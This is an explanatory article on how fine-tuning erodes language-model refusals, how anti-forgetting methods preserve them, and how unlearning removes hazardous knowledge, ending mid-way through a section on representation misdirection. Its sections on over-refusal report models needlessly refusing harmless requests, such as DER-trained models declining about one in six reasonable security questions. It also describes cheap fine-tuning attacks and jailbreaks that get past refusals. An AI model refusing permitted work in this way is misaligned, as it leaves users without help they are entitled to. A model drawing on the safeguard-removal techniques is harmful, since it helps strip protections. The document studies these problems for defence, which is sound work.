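# Preventing forgetting and removing dangerous knowledge in language models: whether the two aims conflict

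## Why would a developer want a model both to remember and to forget?

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a developer trains a neural network on something new. Machine unlearning tries to cause such a loss on purpose, using further training or editing to remove chosen knowledge from a model without the expense of retraining it from scratch. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have reasons to prevent forgetting and to pursue unlearning, often in the same model. They want the model to keep refusing harmful requests after later training, and they want it to lose some of what it knows, such as how to carry out a cyberattack. Researchers have mostly studied the two problems separately, as *A Unified Knowledge Management Framework for Continual Learning and Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out, and most of the work that combines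 them concerns small image classifiers.

### Training and what it overwrites

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The computation runs through a very large set of numbers, the weights, and whatever the model has learned lies in their values. Training adjusts them. A formula called the loss measures how badly the model predicts the training text. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so it is zero for a certain and correct prediction and grows as that probability shrinks. Gradient descent works out, for each weight, which way a small change would lower the loss, moves all the weights slightly that way, and repeats the step on the next batch of text. Fine-tuning is the same procedure continued on a much smaller dataset, for instance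 a company's customer-service conversations. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \; \sum_i -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\, \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

where θ is the set of weights at the start, Δθ the change to them, and a_i the wanted answer to a user's message u_i under the standing instructions s_i. The sum runs over the new examples only. No term in it refers to anything else that the model could do before.

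The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 how much damage that omission can do. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes their experiment. They trained a small network on the seventeen single-digit sums that involve a one (1 + 1 up to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 up to 1 + 9) until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on the seventeen sums that involve a two. Within five rounds of the new sums, its score on the old ones had dropped to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of them right. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually.

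French attributes the forgetting to the network storing everything in one set of shared weights. Weights that suit the new sums can be useless for the old ones, and gradient descent on the new sums does nothing to avoid them. Giving each task its own weights would prevent this, but sharing weights is also what lets a network generalise to inputs it has never seen. French adds that some researchers measured forgetting by how long a network needed to relearn the old material. A network that seemed to have lost everything could often recover it very quickly, though in other cases the loss was more thorough. Researchers now check unlearned models with the same kind of relearning test, in which they train the model a little more and measure how much of the removed knowledge returns.

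Language models are far larger than that network, but *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) still lists catastrophic forgetting as a persistent problem when developers fine-tune a model on one task after another. The field of continual learning tries to train one model on a sequence of tasks without losing what it learned earlier. This matters commercially because developers keep updating models after release, and *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) describes a cycle of further general, instruction and safety training.

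Freezing a model's weights would prevent all forgetting, but it would also prevent all learning. Developers therefore face a trade-off between stability, which preserves old abilities, and plasticity, which lets a model gain new ones. *From Weights to Features* (2026) uses the word "intransigence" for the failure of an overly stable model to learn new tasks, and warns that low forgetting alone does not make continual learning a success. An anti-forgetting method is any training method that preserves old abilities by holding a model to its earlier weights, outputs or data. Many such methods penalise the distance between the new model and a saved earlier version, called the reference model.

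### Refusals that fade

Safe behaviour is one of the things a model can lose. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and Qi and colleagues tested whether this training lasts when a customer fine-tunes the model for some ordinary purpose. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a widely used collection of instructions and helpful answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions, thirty for each of eleven categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 to 5.

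After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a harmless dataset, the share of answers with the worst safety grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly, another harmless dataset, produced somewhat smaller rises. Malware requests were among those where safety declined most consistently. Deliberate attacks are much worse. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share from 1.8% to 88.8%. But the harmless case is awkward for developers because there is no attacker to catch and, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes, filters that look for toxic training data let such examples through.

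Both models are old, but the effect also appears in somewhat newer ones. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These losses were again smaller than those from harmful data.

It is less clear that the loss of safety behaviour is the same phenomenon as the loss of arithmetic. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes, catastrophic forgetting and a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists others from later work, including a few unusual training examples that conflict with safety, overly aggressive training settings, and the shape of the loss around the safe model's weights. It proposes that fine-tuning disrupts an internal mechanism near the output that steers harmful requests towards a refusal. These explanations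 may overlap. Whatever the cause, a developer wants safety training to last, and anti-forgetting methods are an obvious thing to try. Qi and colleagues suggested them as a remedy but did not test them.

### Knowledge that refusals only cover

A model that refuses a dangerous request may still contain the knowledge needed to answer it. A user can reach that knowledge by finding a wording that gets past the refusal (a jailbreak) or by fine-tuning the refusal away. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues for unlearning mainly on the ground that a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model does not have. The argument is aimed at companies that keep their weights private and could remove hazardous knowledge before offering the model to the public.

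The argument is stronger for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and train further. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls arbitrary modification by later users the defining challenge for the safety of such models. The developer cannot recall the copies people download or monitor what they do with them, so a refusal that ten examples can undo offers little protection.

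Governments have also taken an interest in unlearning. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) quotes the claim, from an international scientific report on AI safety, that unlearning could help remove capabilities useful for explosives, biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks. The paper is sceptical because much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both good and bad uses. Deleting all of high-school chemistry to rule out a chemical weapon, for example, would remove far too much.

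Cybersecurity is probably the hardest case, because defenders and attackers study the same flaws. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model without a detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them. They also doubt that deleting facts is enough, since a model might rebuild an exploit from basic programming concepts that nobody would want to remove. Li and colleagues accept that unlearning can hurt defenders as much as attackers. They propose serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved professionals, which works only while the developer controls access to the original weights.

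### What counts as having forgotten

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the classical definition of unlearning, which concerns data. Let D be the full training set and F the forget set, the part whose influence the developer wants to remove. The retain set R is everything else, D \ F, and the model should perform as well on it as before. The ideal result is the model that the same training procedure would have produced from R alone, called the retrained model. Because training involves chance, the definition compares distributions of models. Unlearning is exact if the distribution of unlearned models equals that of retrained ones, and approximate if the distance between the two stays below a chosen tolerance τ.

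A model that refuses every question about F does not meet this ideal, because a retrained model would answer some of them by inference or luck. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that retraining a large language model is usually too expensive. Outside auditors also cannot see the training data. Developers therefore adjust the finished model instead. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) gives the typical objective as a sum of two parts, one that drives the model away from the forget set and a retain penalty for any loss of ability on the retain set.

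Hazardous knowledge fits the definition badly, because knowing how to carry out a cyberattack is not a list of documents. Li and colleagues had to approximate such knowledge with passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and for their retain set they used WikiText, a collection of general encyclopaedia text. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out that the model must keep every fact outside the target, a far larger set that nobody has written down, and that the choice of retain examples in effect decides where the forgetting stops. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for the deletion of a defined dataset and use another term, such as "suppression", for the rest. They are right that the guarantees differ, but safety researchers generally use the word in the wider sense.

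The usual yardstick in that work is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues built with subject experts for more than $200,000. It consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random scores 25%. Li and colleagues counted 4,157 questions; the set that *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes has roughly 1,270 in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. To avoid publishing a manual, the authors asked about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge instead of the most dangerous facts themselves. Successful unlearning should push the WMDP score towards 25% and leave the score on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, where it was. Li and colleagues came fairly close to this with their own method on two open-weight models:

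| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B after unlearning | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B after unlearning | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

A model that knows a share k of the answers to four-choice questions and guesses the rest will score k + (1 − k)/4. Zephyr's 42.9% on the cyber questions therefore corresponds to knowing only about 24% of the answers, so it had little of this knowledge to lose. The overall drop in MMLU was small, but the drops in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the target, were large. That is a sign of entanglement, which means that dangerous and harmless knowledge share the same weights or internal features.

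The 25% floor is not entirely reliable either. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so they built a reduced set of 868 questions to limit such shortcuts. They stress that the biology test covers facts, not the ability to make a weapon. However, Li and colleagues held back 122 especially sensitive biology questions, and their models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. WMDP therefore seems a reasonable proxy for what a model will reveal when asked directly. But a low score could result from either removal, which takes the knowledge out of the weights, or suppression, which only stops the model from showing it.

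### Where the two aims could collide

Suppose a company fine-tunes its coding assistant every month on new programming tasks. To keep the model refusing harmful requests, it uses an anti-forgetting method that penalises departures from the previous version. After a year, the company decides that refusals are not a strong enough safeguard and asks its engineers to make the model forget how to carry out cyberattacks. But unless someone designed the anti-forgetting method to exclude that knowledge, it has been protecting it along with the refusals.

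The protection could interfere with the removal before, during or after it. Before the removal, months of protected training may have fixed the hazardous knowledge more firmly in place than ordinary fine-tuning would. During it, the engineers need a retain penalty so that the assistant can still write code, but where attack and defence depend on the same weights, that penalty may hinder the changes that forgetting requires. When the monthly updates resume afterwards, they may restore the knowledge if the reference model is a version from before the removal, or if the company uses replay (mixing stored examples of old data into the new training). So far these are suspicions based on how the methods work.

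Wanting a model both to remember and to forget is not contradictory. In continual learning, the ideal is a model trained on all the data at once. In unlearning, it is a model retrained without the data it should forget. *A Unified Knowledge Management Framework* combines these into one ideal, a model trained on everything the developer wants it to learn and nothing the developer wants it to forget. But no company can retrain a model from scratch for every request, so developers have to approximate this ideal by repeatedly updating weights that already hold both the knowledge to keep and the knowledge to remove.

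## How do methods against forgetting work, and do they keep models safe?

The company with the coding assistant needs to add something to ordinary fine-tuning, whose loss covers only the new examples. Four methods from continual learning are obvious candidates: elastic weight consolidation (EWC), learning without forgetting (LwF), averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) and dark experience replay (DER). Their inventors tried them on image classifiers, and EWC also on Atari games. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) adapted all four to language models, treating safety training as the old task and a customer's fine-tuning as the new one. The formulas below for EWC, LwF and DER follow that paper's versions. In them, θ is the weights in training, θ^safe is the saved weights of the safety-trained reference model, and L_user is the usual loss on the customer's data D_user.

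### Holding weights or internal states in place

EWC penalises changes to the weights themselves. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare the penalty to a spring that anchors each weight to its old value:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{user}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta_i^{safe}\right)^2$$

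Here λ sets the overall strength of the protection, and F_i, the Fisher information of weight i, sets how strongly that weight is pulled back toward its old value. Fisher information measures how sensitive the model's predictions on the old task are to a small change in the weight. Near a minimum of the old loss, it equals the curvature, so the old loss rises steeply when a weight with high Fisher information moves.

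Suppose a weight θ starts at a, and the new task's loss is ½(θ − b)², so training on that task alone would move the weight to b. With the spring attached, the weight settles a fraction 1/(1 + λF) of the way from a to b. It covers a tenth of the distance if λF is 9 and nine tenths if λF is 1/9. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tried springs of equal stiffness on a series of handwritten-digit tasks. The network forgot less of the old task but could not learn the new one properly. When they used Fisher information to set each spring's stiffness, the network could learn the new task and still remember the old one.

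A developer who computes F on refusals will protect the weights that matter for refusing. But holding those weights in place also protects whatever else depends on them, so under entanglement EWC would also preserve some hazardous knowledge. Another problem is that importance values measured on an early task may no longer be trustworthy several tasks later. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, suggest that this is why EWC did much worse than replay in their image experiments.

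LwF leaves the weights free and constrains what the model computes. *Learning without Forgetting* (2016) describes the original procedure, which records the old network's outputs on the new task's images and trains the network to keep producing them while it learns the new labels. It needs no old data. Alssum and colleagues match the last hidden state instead, meaning the list of numbers h(x) from which a language model calculates its next-token probabilities for an input x:

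$$\mathcal{L}_{LwF} = \mathcal{L}_{user}(\theta) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{user}} \left\| h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta^{safe}}(x) \right\|^2$$

LwF compares the model with the reference model on the customer's own data. It preserves everything the reference model does on those inputs, wanted or unwanted, and preserves nothing directly on other inputs. If the customer's data consists of maths problems, the penalty is never computed on a harmful request, and refusals survive only because keeping hidden states stable on maths also limits how far the shared weights drift. The coding assistant is more worrying because its monthly data is code. LwF would keep the model's internal representations of code close to its earlier ones, which presumably include what it knows about vulnerabilities. This follows from the formula, but Alssum and colleagues did not measure hazardous knowledge, only refusals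 and task scores.

### Correcting the update, or replaying old examples

A-GEM and DER both keep a small store of old examples. A-GEM uses them to check each training step. The gradient lists the slope of the loss for each weight, and training steps against it. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, require that no step should raise the average loss on the stored examples. At each step the method computes a gradient g on the new data and a gradient r on a random batch from the store. If their dot product is zero or positive, the step goes ahead unchanged. If it is negative, the two conflict, and the method removes the conflicting part of g:

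$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot r}{\|r\|^2}\, r$$

For example, a model with only two weights might have a task gradient of (1, −1) and a safety gradient of (0, 1). An ordinary step would lower the first weight and raise the second, which would increase the safety loss. The dot product of the gradients is 1 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = −1, and because it is negative, they conflict. The safety gradient has a squared length of 1, so the corrected gradient is (1, −1) + (0, 1) = (1, 0). The step now lowers the first weight and leaves the second unchanged. The safety loss stays level, and the task loss falls about half as fast as it would with the ordinary step.

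A-GEM's guarantee holds only for small steps, and only for an average over the stored examples. Refusals of malware requests could therefore weaken while refusals of another kind of request improve. A-GEM's slower predecessor, GEM, instead set a separate constraint for each old task.

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same projection for safe fine-tuning, then adds the safety gradient. With equal weighting, the step in the two-weight example becomes (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), which lowers the safety loss.

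DER trains on the stored examples. Buzzega and colleagues save each old input together with the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to every possible answer before turning them into probabilities. These carry more information than the correct answer alone, since they also record how the model ranks the wrong ones. In the version for language models, the store B holds unsafe prompts x with the logits z that the safety-trained model produced for them:

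$$\mathcal{L}_{DER} = \mathcal{L}_{user}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,z) \sim B} \left\| f_\theta(x) - z \right\|^2$$

where f_θ(x) are the current logits. What DER protects depends on what the developer puts in the store. Unsafe prompts and refusals protect refusing. A store of old programming exercises would protect programming, along with whatever the reference model knows about exploits that those exercises happen to draw on.

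### What happened to refusals

Alssum and colleagues started from a LLaMA2-7B model without safety training and trained it on 10,000 safety examples. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that look harmful. They then fine-tuned the safe model, as a customer might, on 5,000 GSM8K maths problems, 5,000 film-review sentences to label as positive or negative, or 10,000 Python programming tasks. The methods that store earlier examples could use safety examples amounting to 5% of the task data. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, averaged over three test sets. Another language model judged whether each answer was unsafe.

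They also tried two further methods. Refresh Learning replays old examples but precedes each update with a small step of deliberate unlearning. MagMax merges models after training, keeping for each weight the largest change that any task made to it. These are the results when the customer's data was harmless:

| Method | Maths: attack success | Maths: solved | Reviews: attack success | Reviews: correct | Code: attack success | Code: solved |
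|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

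Most of these methods work very well on harmless data, though they lower the task score by a few points. EWC is the exception. With it, nearly half of the attacks on the maths model still succeeded, and on code it more than halved the model's ability to learn the task. Its penalty for changing weights was apparently too weak for maths and too strong for code.

The comparison with plain fine-tuning somewhat favours DER, A-GEM and Refresh Learning, because they used safety examples during the customer's training and plain fine-tuning did not. A second experiment, in which a tenth of the customer's data consisted of harmful requests with compliant answers, helps to separate the effect of the examples from that of the methods. Plain fine-tuning gave attack success rates of 76.7% on maths, 78.3% on reviews and 86.9% on code. SafeInstr, an existing defence that mixes safety examples into the data,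 reduced these to 5.8%, 6.4% and 7.2%. DER reduced them to 2.3%, 5.9% and 1.7%. Most of the reduction therefore came from including safety examples, and DER's stored logits lowered the rates further.

A-GEM did worse than simple mixing on two of the three tasks, with 16.6% on maths and 15.0% on reviews. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to the direct conflict between the harmful examples and the safety objective. The formula also suggests that A-GEM can't restore refusals once they have weakened, because it only blocks steps that would make the stored refusals less likely and never trains on them. SafeGrad, which does train on safety examples, did better in its own tests. Yi and colleagues report that when 5% to 25% of the training data was harmful, Gemma-3-4B gave unsafe answers 4.0% of the time on average, against 49.4% with plain fine-tuning. Ten or twenty safety examples were enough,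 though the method used almost four times as much computing as plain fine-tuning.

On the maths task, LwF's attack success rate rose from 2.7% with 10% harmful data to 55.6% with 20% and 59.9% with 30%. DER's rate was still 4.8% at 30%. LwF adds no examples of refusals to the training data. When the customer's data contains a harmful request, one part of the loss rewards the compliant answer, while the other holds the model to the hidden state that used to lead to a refusal. With enough such examples, the first part outweighs the second. LwF's result at 10% may also be less reliable than it looks, because its attack success rates are identical to the decimal for clean and poisoned data on all three tasks, which could be a copying error.

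DER has a different drawback, which is that it refuses more harmless requests. Alssum and colleagues tested the models from the 10% experiment on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. After maths training, DER refused 14.4% of them, LwF 3.0% and plain fine-tuning 1.3%. After code training, DER refused 16.1%. Plain fine-tuning's rate is low partly because it produced models that refuse almost nothing. Still, a coding assistant that refused about one in six reasonable security questions would annoy people who defend software.

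There is less evidence from other model families. The tests on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B covered only DER, LwF and one existing defence, and only on maths. With DER, attack success fell from 83.7% to 7.1% on Mistral and from 78.8% to 4.0% on Gemma. With LwF, it fell to 12.5% on Mistral and 11.1% on Gemma, but the share of maths problems Mistral solved also fell, from 49.8% to 36.6%.

### When the reference model is not safe

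DER, as Alssum and colleagues used it, does two things at once: it shows the model unsafe prompts again, and it holds the model to earlier outputs. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, pull these apart. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in a row (completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions) with the same 500 stored examples in every replay run. Of these, 350 were harmful prompts with refusals and 150 were harmless prompts with helpful answers. Their loss has a switch for each ingredient:

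$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{task} + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(X_r), Y_r) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(f_\theta(X_r), Z_r)$$

The β term is the usual loss on the written answers Y_r to the stored prompts X_r. The α term is the mean squared distance between the model's current logits and the logits Z_r it produced before fine-tuning. Experience replay (ER) uses only the β term, DER uses only the α term, and DER++ uses both. The table gives averages over three task orders. "Harmful answers" are answers to requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and "needless refusals" are refusals of harmless requests chosen to look dangerous.

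| Training | Mistral: harmful answers | Mistral: needless refusals | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Plain | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| ER | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| DER | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| DER++ | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

DER kept both models close to their original behavior. Llama still gave few harmful answers and needlessly refused a great many requests. Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests, even though Ruellan and Benavides-Prado had filled the store only with harmful prompts that Mistral already refused. ER made Mistral far safer than it had ever been, but also far more prone to needless refusals. DER did so well for Alssum and colleagues because they had just trained their reference model to refuse.

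Developers can partly adjust the balance between refusing and helping. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado made half the stored prompts harmless in two of the task orders on Mistral, the model trained with DER++ refused 11 to 15 percentage points fewer harmless requests, but harmful answers rose by 1 to 6 points. Scores on the three tasks were similar under all the methods, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the needless refusals.

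Closeness to the reference model is also a poor guide to safety when measured in the model's internal activations. Earlier research had linked refusing to a single direction in these activations, and the authors checked how well each method preserved it. On Mistral, DER kept the direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.976 to the original (1 would mean identical). ER changed it much more, reducing the similarity to 0.718, but the model trained with ER gave far fewer harmful answers.

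### Leaving out the examples that do the damage

Unlike these methods, which all add something to the training, the method in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) removes examples. The researchers measured how large a gradient each harmless example produces, meaning how strongly it would change the model, and found that the examples with the largest gradients did the most harm to safety. In Dolly, the instruction dataset they examined, these mostly have very short answers, about 12 tokens on average against 55 for examples in the middle of the range. Short answers produce large gradients because a chat model that has learned to write at length needs a large correction to produce one word.

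Their method therefore trains on the fifth of each batch whose gradients are closest to the median. It needs no safety examples and no reference model. Over four tasks in sequence, attack success fell from 36.7% to 10.2% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 44.2% to 18.3% on LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 16.6% to 6.0% on Qwen3-4B. Some of that drop comes from training on less data, since random selection lowered the rates to 31.1%, 31.9% and 11.8%. Selecting by gradient adds 51% to the computation. Because the method avoids large changes without targeting any particular behavior, it should protect hazardous knowledge about as well as refusals.

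EWC, which Bach and colleagues included for comparison, was again inconsistent. It lowered the rate to 17.4% on Qwen2.5 but only to 40.2% on LLaMA-3.1, where it also did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning on the HarmBench requests (31.0% against 27.8%). More surprisingly, a penalty on the distance between the new and the aligned model's output probabilities, a method closely related to LwF, hardly helped on any of the three models. LwF's good results with harmless data may therefore depend on details such as the strength of the penalty or the use of hidden states instead of outputs.

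### Is losing safety ordinary forgetting?

Models may lose safety through the same process that causes catastrophic forgetting, since refusals and arithmetic both depend on shared weights that new training overwrites. If this fully explains the loss of safety, methods designed to prevent forgetting should also protect safety, and methods designed to protect safety should also preserve ordinary skills.

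Alssum and colleagues tested the first half of this prediction, and it mostly held on harmless data. Bach and colleagues have some evidence for the second half. On Qwen3, their selection method reduced the average loss on earlier tasks from 18.5 points to 4.3, and they conclude that the same examples cause both kinds of damage "through the same mechanism".

The success of replay is weaker evidence than it seems, however, that safety is lost through forgetting. Training on refusals would make a model refuse more, whatever had weakened its refusals. ER cut Mistral's harmful answers from 52.1% to 1.0%, and restoring forgotten behaviour cannot explain that result because Mistral had never been that safe. Poisoned data does not fit the forgetting explanation very well either, because a harmful example teaches the opposite of a refusal, whereas a maths problem interferes with one only by accident.

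Yi and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the directions of the customer's gradient and the safety gradient. The similarity is negative when the two directions conflict. It was −0.16 when all the customer's data was harmful, −0.05 when a quarter was, and 0.02 when none was. The last result is harder to explain, because they found no conflict on harmless data, yet Qi and colleagues had shown that harmless data erodes refusals.

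An average over billions of weights could hide a conflict in the few that matter. Bach and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested whether training examples push a model back towards its state before safety training. Across all the weights, the similarity was about 0.006 even where a relationship existed. The values on Qwen2.5 were clearer when they compared only the thousand weights that safety training had changed most within one part of the last layer: 0.119 for large-gradient examples and 0.104 for moderate-gradient ones. The difference between the two groups is still small, and the effect was weaker on LLaMA-3.1.

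The other explanation is curvature. A model that already refuses reliably sits near a minimum of the safety loss, where the safety gradient is close to zero and its direction means little. A step at right angles to that gradient can still climb the side of the valley. For a step of size η along g, the safety loss changes by roughly

$$-\eta\, g^\top g_{safe} + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g^\top H g$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the safety loss. The cosine concerns only the first term. EWC tries to control the second, using the Fisher information as a rough stand-in for H, so its poor record with refusals is a little disappointing for this explanation. The approximation may simply be too crude, since it treats every weight separately.

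A toy experiment tested the prediction that a monitor tracking a model's gradients and internal activations would raise an alarm before forgetting changed the model's behaviour. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, learned an ordinary skill and a refusal, and then trained on an unrelated task. The prediction failed for the ordinary skill because accuracy dropped below 90% within 20 steps, and the alarm came at step 60. It held for the refusal, which lasted 210, 300 and 2,000 steps in three nearly identical runs. The model's internal preference for refusing over complying shrank smoothly in all three, long before the behaviour changed. But fine-tuning undoes refusals quickly in real chat models, so one would not expect a refusal to outlast an ordinary skill, and this hand-made refusal may be a poor stand-in for theirs.

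## How does unlearning work, and why does it need protection against forgetting?

Ordinary maths problems can wear away a model's refusals, so it is not hard to make a model forget. The hard part is making it forget one subject and little else. Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model on the sum of a forget term and a retain penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{forget}(\theta; F) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{retain}(\theta; R)$$

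The number α sets the strength of the protection.

### Running training backwards

Gradient ascent is the simplest forget term. It raises the loss on the forget set instead of lowering it. For a prompt x and an answer y that the model should lose, this means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim F} \left[ \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

The idea is that climbing back up the slope that training once descended should undo what the model learned from those examples.

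Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. In ordinary training, the gradient on a token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that token, so it shrinks as the model learns to predict the token. Gradient ascent drives p towards 0, so the gradient grows towards 1 and stays large even for tokens the model has already stopped predicting. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proved for a simple classifier that the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps. They call the result catastrophic collapse.

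TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) is a test built on profiles of 200 invented authors, with twenty questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the profiles and then try to make it unlearn some of them. Because nobody had written about these authors before, training a comparison model that never saw the chosen profiles takes little compute. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove 1% of the authors from Llama-2-7B-chat, the model came closest to the comparison model at the sixth step. After that, both its forgetting and its general ability deteriorated sharply. Stopping early would help, but the best time to stop varied from case to case with no clear pattern.

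Collapsed models produce repeated words or gibberish whatever the question. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examined how such models use their prompts by deleting one prompt token at a time and measuring how far the log-probability of the answer fell. A few keywords had much of the influence on a working model's answer, but no token mattered in a collapsed model.

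They blame the forget term because it treats all words alike. In the question "When did Samuel Paty get killed?", only the name and "killed" have much to do with the knowledge being removed, but gradient ascent also disturbs how the model handles "when", "did" and "get". This explanation is plausible, though they support it with an example rather than a count. They list two causes of collapse: training without a retain penalty and training for too long. Their measurements came from longer training, mostly with a penalty, so they are better evidence that a penalty can fail than of how much it helps.

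Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with the most obvious penalty, which is ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GD} = \mathbb{E}_{F} \left[ \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \right] - \mathbb{E}_{R} \left[ \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

Zhang, Qian and colleagues trace this penalty to *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, a paper by Bo Liu, Qiang Liu and Peter Stone, so the link with anti-forgetting research goes back to at least 2022.

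Gradient ascent has worked poorly on hazardous knowledge, even with protection against forgetting. Li and colleagues, who built WMDP, tested an earlier method called LLMU on Zephyr-7B. LLMU combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on other text. The model's WMDP biology score fell by only about four points, while its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible score.

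### Slowing the ascent

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a repair of gradient ascent by Zhang, Lin and colleagues. They started from a common way of training chat models, in which the developer supplies a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt, and kept only the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{F} \left[ \log \left( 1 + \left( \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{ref}(y \mid x)} \right)^{\beta} \right) \right]$$

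Here p_ref is the probability that the original model gave to the answer. The gradient is the same as for gradient ascent, except that each example has a weight:

$$w = \frac{2\, p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta} + p_{ref}^{\beta}}$$

Before the first step, the two probabilities are equal, so w is 1. With β = 1, w falls to 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18, when an answer's probability has dropped to a tenth of its original value, and to about 0.02 when it has dropped to a hundredth. Examples the model has already forgotten therefore have almost no effect on training. In the simple classifier, the distance from the original parameters now grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If β is close to zero, w stays near 1 and NPO is nearly the same as gradient ascent.

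When the task was to forget 10% of the TOFU authors, NPO with ordinary training on the retain set was the only method compared that passed a statistical test of resemblance to the retrained model and also kept most of its general ability. Its answers about the forgotten authors were fluent and followed the right sentence pattern, but the details were false. A model that has never heard of someone behaves in roughly the same way, though a user might prefer an honest refusal. Models trained to answer "I don't know" also claimed ignorance when asked commonsense questions.

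### Scrambling internal states

Gradient ascent and NPO both act on the probabilities of answers. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP, acts on the hidden state at one chosen layer. They draw a random vector u of length 1, keep it fixed, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{RMU} = \mathbb{E}_{F} \left\| h_\theta(x) - c\,u \right\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{R} \left\| h_\theta(x) - h_{ref}(x) \right\|^2$$

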